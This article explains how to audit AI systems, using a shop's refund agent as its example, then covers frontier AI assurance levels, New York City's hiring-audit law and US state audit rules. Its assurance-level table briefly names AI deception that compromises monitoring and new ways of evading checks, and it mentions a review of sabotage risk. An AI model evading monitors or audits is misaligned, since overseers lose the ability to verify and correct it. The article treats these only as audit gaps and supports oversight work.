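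| Held | Used | Needed | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | An old key to the entire order database, which the shop should revoke |
| Yes | Yes | No | Payment details that the agent reads because they now come with each order |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refunds above 50 dollars with approval, which no recent ticket happened to call for |
| No | No | Yes | Past refunds, which staff have to look up by hand |

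The auditor then attempts forbidden actions in a test copy, such as a 72-dollar refund without approval. The auditor should send these calls straight to the gateway with the agent's credentials. If the auditor asked the agent for the refund instead, the model might refuse, and the auditor would not learn whether anything outside the model enforces the limit. The test copy also has to run the same policy file as the live system, which the auditor can confirm by comparing hashes.

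To check the evaluations, the auditor reruns a random sample of the tests behind a recent release and compares the results with those on file. A few differences are normal, because language models don't always repeat their answers. But if the file shows 90 passes out of 100 and the rerun gives 70, the shop should explain the difference. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the auditor can only regrade the stored answers.

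Checking whether bad results have consequences is harder. The auditor takes every failing result from the testing software's log and traces what happened next, for example whether the team stopped the release and fixed the fault, or somebody waived the test or moved the threshold. If no test has failed all year, the auditor can submit a deliberately faulty version, such as one that refuses every refund for broken goods, and see whether anything stops it before it reaches customers.

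To check the records, the auditor picks past actions and applies the reconstruction test described earlier. The auditor should draw the sample from the payment service's statements and the mail server's log rather than from the traces, because an action that bypassed the gateway left no trace. Someone who did not build the system should do the reconstruction, since the builder may fill gaps from memory.

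Auditing decisions means matching deployments against change records in both directions. Suppose the shop deployed 60 changes in half a year and has 57 change records, two of them for approved changes that never went live. Only 55 records match a deployment, so five deployments have no record, although the totals differ by only three. The auditor finds those five by looking for a record of each deployment, and the two unused approvals by looking for a deployment for each record. The auditor should also check that each version that went live has the same hash as the version the owner approved. A supplier's unannounced change won't appear in the deployment log, but it may show up in the traces as a different model release.

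### Why one visit is not enough

Auditors can quickly and cheaply check that a control exists on a given date, which is enough to find controls that nobody built. Checking that a control worked over a period takes longer. Accountants make this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which many technology suppliers commission to reassure customers about their controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

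A system that changes weekly goes through about 26 versions in half a year, and an auditor who visits once examines one of them. Suppose someone lifted the shop's rule on email addresses for three of those weeks. An auditor who arrived on a random day would have a 3 in 26 chance, or 12%, of finding it switched off. If staff knew the date in advance, the chance would be lower.

The shop can make a longer check practical by having software attempt the forbidden refund in the test copy every night and store the result. The auditor then confirms that no nights are missing and repeats a few of the attempts.

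### How many changes to examine

Organisations with many changes need to sample them. If 5% of changes lack approval, each randomly chosen change has a 95% chance of looking fine, so the chance of finding at least one unapproved change among 59 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

This is the smallest sample that reaches 95%, assuming a large pool of changes. If the shop had made only 100 changes, five of them unapproved, a sample of 45 would be enough, because the auditor never draws the same change twice.

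Finding approval for all 59 changes in a sample does not prove that every change had it. If 1% of all changes lacked approval, a sample of 59 would still include none of them 55% of the time. For the average firm in the FCA's sample, which made about 2,300 major changes a year, 1% would be about 23 unapproved changes.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a missing approval. If staff had convincingly backdated half of the missing approvals, the chance of finding one would fall from 95% to 78%. A genuine approval may still have come from someone who clicked without reading. Random sampling also gives every change the same chance of being checked, though a new email tool matters far more than a corrected spelling, so it is sensible to examine every high-risk change and sample the rest.

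One bad result does not give a reliable rate either. If an audit finds one unapproved change in a sample of 59, the true share of unapproved changes could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%. Finding out how that change got through is more useful, because the same gap may have let others through.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Companies that build frontier AI are harder to audit because they run many models at once and keep most of the relevant facts secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes independent audits of these companies, based on access to non-public information. It counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if the system is no more than a year behind the best available. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

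| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information about that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
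| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

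The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In their view, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

At AAL-2, auditors reproduce some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its release rules. At AAL-1, they mostly accept what the company tells them, so a favourable report means little more than that they found no glaring problem in one system. A company could pass while internally running a riskier model that the auditors never saw.

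The case for continuous audit is that an audit's findings, like a launch approval, go out of date when the system changes. For instance, an audit of Claude Sonnet 4 that ended in July 2025 could not have detected the routing error that began on 5 August. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking the parts that change faster more often. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the live service automatically. They would state the model version and safeguards that each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when any of these changed materially.

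According to the proposal, nobody has yet agreed what counts as a material change here either. If the threshold is too low, the certificate will lapse every week and customers will stop paying attention to it, but if the threshold is too high, the certificate will stay valid after it no longer describes the system.

### Objections to outside audits

Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality. Giving an auditor access to a model's weights creates another way for them to be stolen, and an auditor who works for several competitors could leak secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already open their books to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. Auditors could work on the company's premises, using monitored computers. Software can also let both sides run a test without seeing each other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's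 AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in production. The reply is therefore convincing for documents and interviews, but less so for the weights of a leading model.

Audit fees are a weak objection for the largest developers. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 0.12% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Staff time and delayed releases may cost more, and a careful company bears these costs that a careless rival avoids, which is one argument for making audits universal. Smaller organisations face a harder choice, because cheap audits will spread more easily but find less. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University observed that the insight from an assessment often depends on how much someone invests in it.

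Independence is the hardest problem, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. A fee that does not depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. In financial auditing, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is often treated as a threat to independence. An auditor whose fees came equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each, so a specialist in this small market would struggle to stay under either limit. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a public body that inspects the auditors. It also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on finding ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and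 Apollo Research, so they have experience of audits and an interest in the demand for them.

There are also too few qualified auditors, and many of the experts hold shares in AI companies. The proposed remedies, which will take time, include accreditation, training for academic researchers, and teams in which a lead auditor without such shares hires specialists for narrow tasks. A law that requires more audits than competent people can perform will lead to superficial ones, and New York City's experience suggests this is a realistic worry.

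### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates that they use the tool. The audits cover sex and race, not permissions or records, but this is one of the few AI audit requirements whose results outsiders have studied.

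For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* covers the same study but counts only the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. Of these, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. The law applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. An employer may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this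 situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the rule or is exempt from it.

The published audits also have problems. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 that the researchers could find up to November 2024. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but the team has published its data and code.

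The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If another 20 applicants did not give their sex but were all women, including them would lower the ratio to 0.67 if none advanced (a rate of 40 ÷ 120) and raise it to 1 if all did (60 ÷ 120).

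In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group, a worst case they acknowledge is unlikely. If those applicants resembled the others, 28% would be. Many of these audits therefore could not establish whether the tool met the usual standard of 0.8. A few used test data that had little to do with real hiring, including scores produced by a random-number function.

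The audits were also poorly suited to tools that change. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a different result in 2024 reflected a new tool or new applicants. Some employers and auditors posted new reports at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. The researchers recommend that future laws require version numbers and a permanent public archive.

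### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

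The department didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have. A check on a single date would have found a sound procedure on file, and only looking at how staff had handled actual cases could show that they weren't following it.

The comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Low complaint numbers were therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. DLA Piper does not give the number of calls, so the percentage may come from a small sample.

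The 17 findings are potential violations, and the department says there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review does not show how the many employers that published nothing behaved. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

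A later state audit found that the city relied on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). An auditor who starts from such a list will miss any tool that an agency left off, just as an auditor who starts from change records will miss unrecorded changes.

### Published reviews of AI developers

Outside reviews of the developers themselves are fewer and depend on the developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. Government institutes in the UK and US found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

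These cases show that outsiders can find things a developer missed, but not how often, because developers choose whom to admit and can influence what gets published. As of December 2025, most assessors had only an ordinary customer's access, worked under confidential contracts, and examined a system once. They focused on what models can do, with little attention to how companies make decisions, so their reviews provide almost no evidence about permissions, change records or accountable owners.

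### Audit duties as of December 2026

Illinois has passed the clearest audit requirement for frontier developers in the US. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes its central requirement as an annual independent audit of safety practices. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*). No developer has been audited under it because the audits don't begin until 2028 (Tam, *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules).

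How much these audits reveal will depend on the standard that auditors apply. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer had followed its policy all year, even if the policy was weak.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires anyone to be audited. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit compliance with the state's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must describe the audit's limitations and keep their reports for ten years. The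 article gives two different deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit of its developer by one of these auditors is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers some reason to commission one, though nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give it. An executive order of 18 September called for recommendations by 16 November on stationing auditors inside AI laboratories and on an emergency shutdown for frontier models.

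Several federal bills would require audits, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined in September calls for independent external audits, with a board committee overseeing the reports. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding, so a company that skipped its audit would not break any law.

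Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given companies a defence against enforcement if they followed a recognised framework and also found and fixed their own violations. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped the defence, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, however, the new law requires developers to tell the businesses that use their decision-making tools about material updates.

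The two frameworks were ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the NIST framework is voluntary guidance for which the agency issues no certificate. California will let auditors reuse work done under either framework, or for a SOC 2 report, after they check what that work leaves out.

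An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and reviews. The shop could earn one with a written procedure for setting refund limits, even if its gateway failed to enforce them. A customer who wants to know whether the limit works should ask for the results of the tests that attempted forbidden refunds, with the test dates and system versions.
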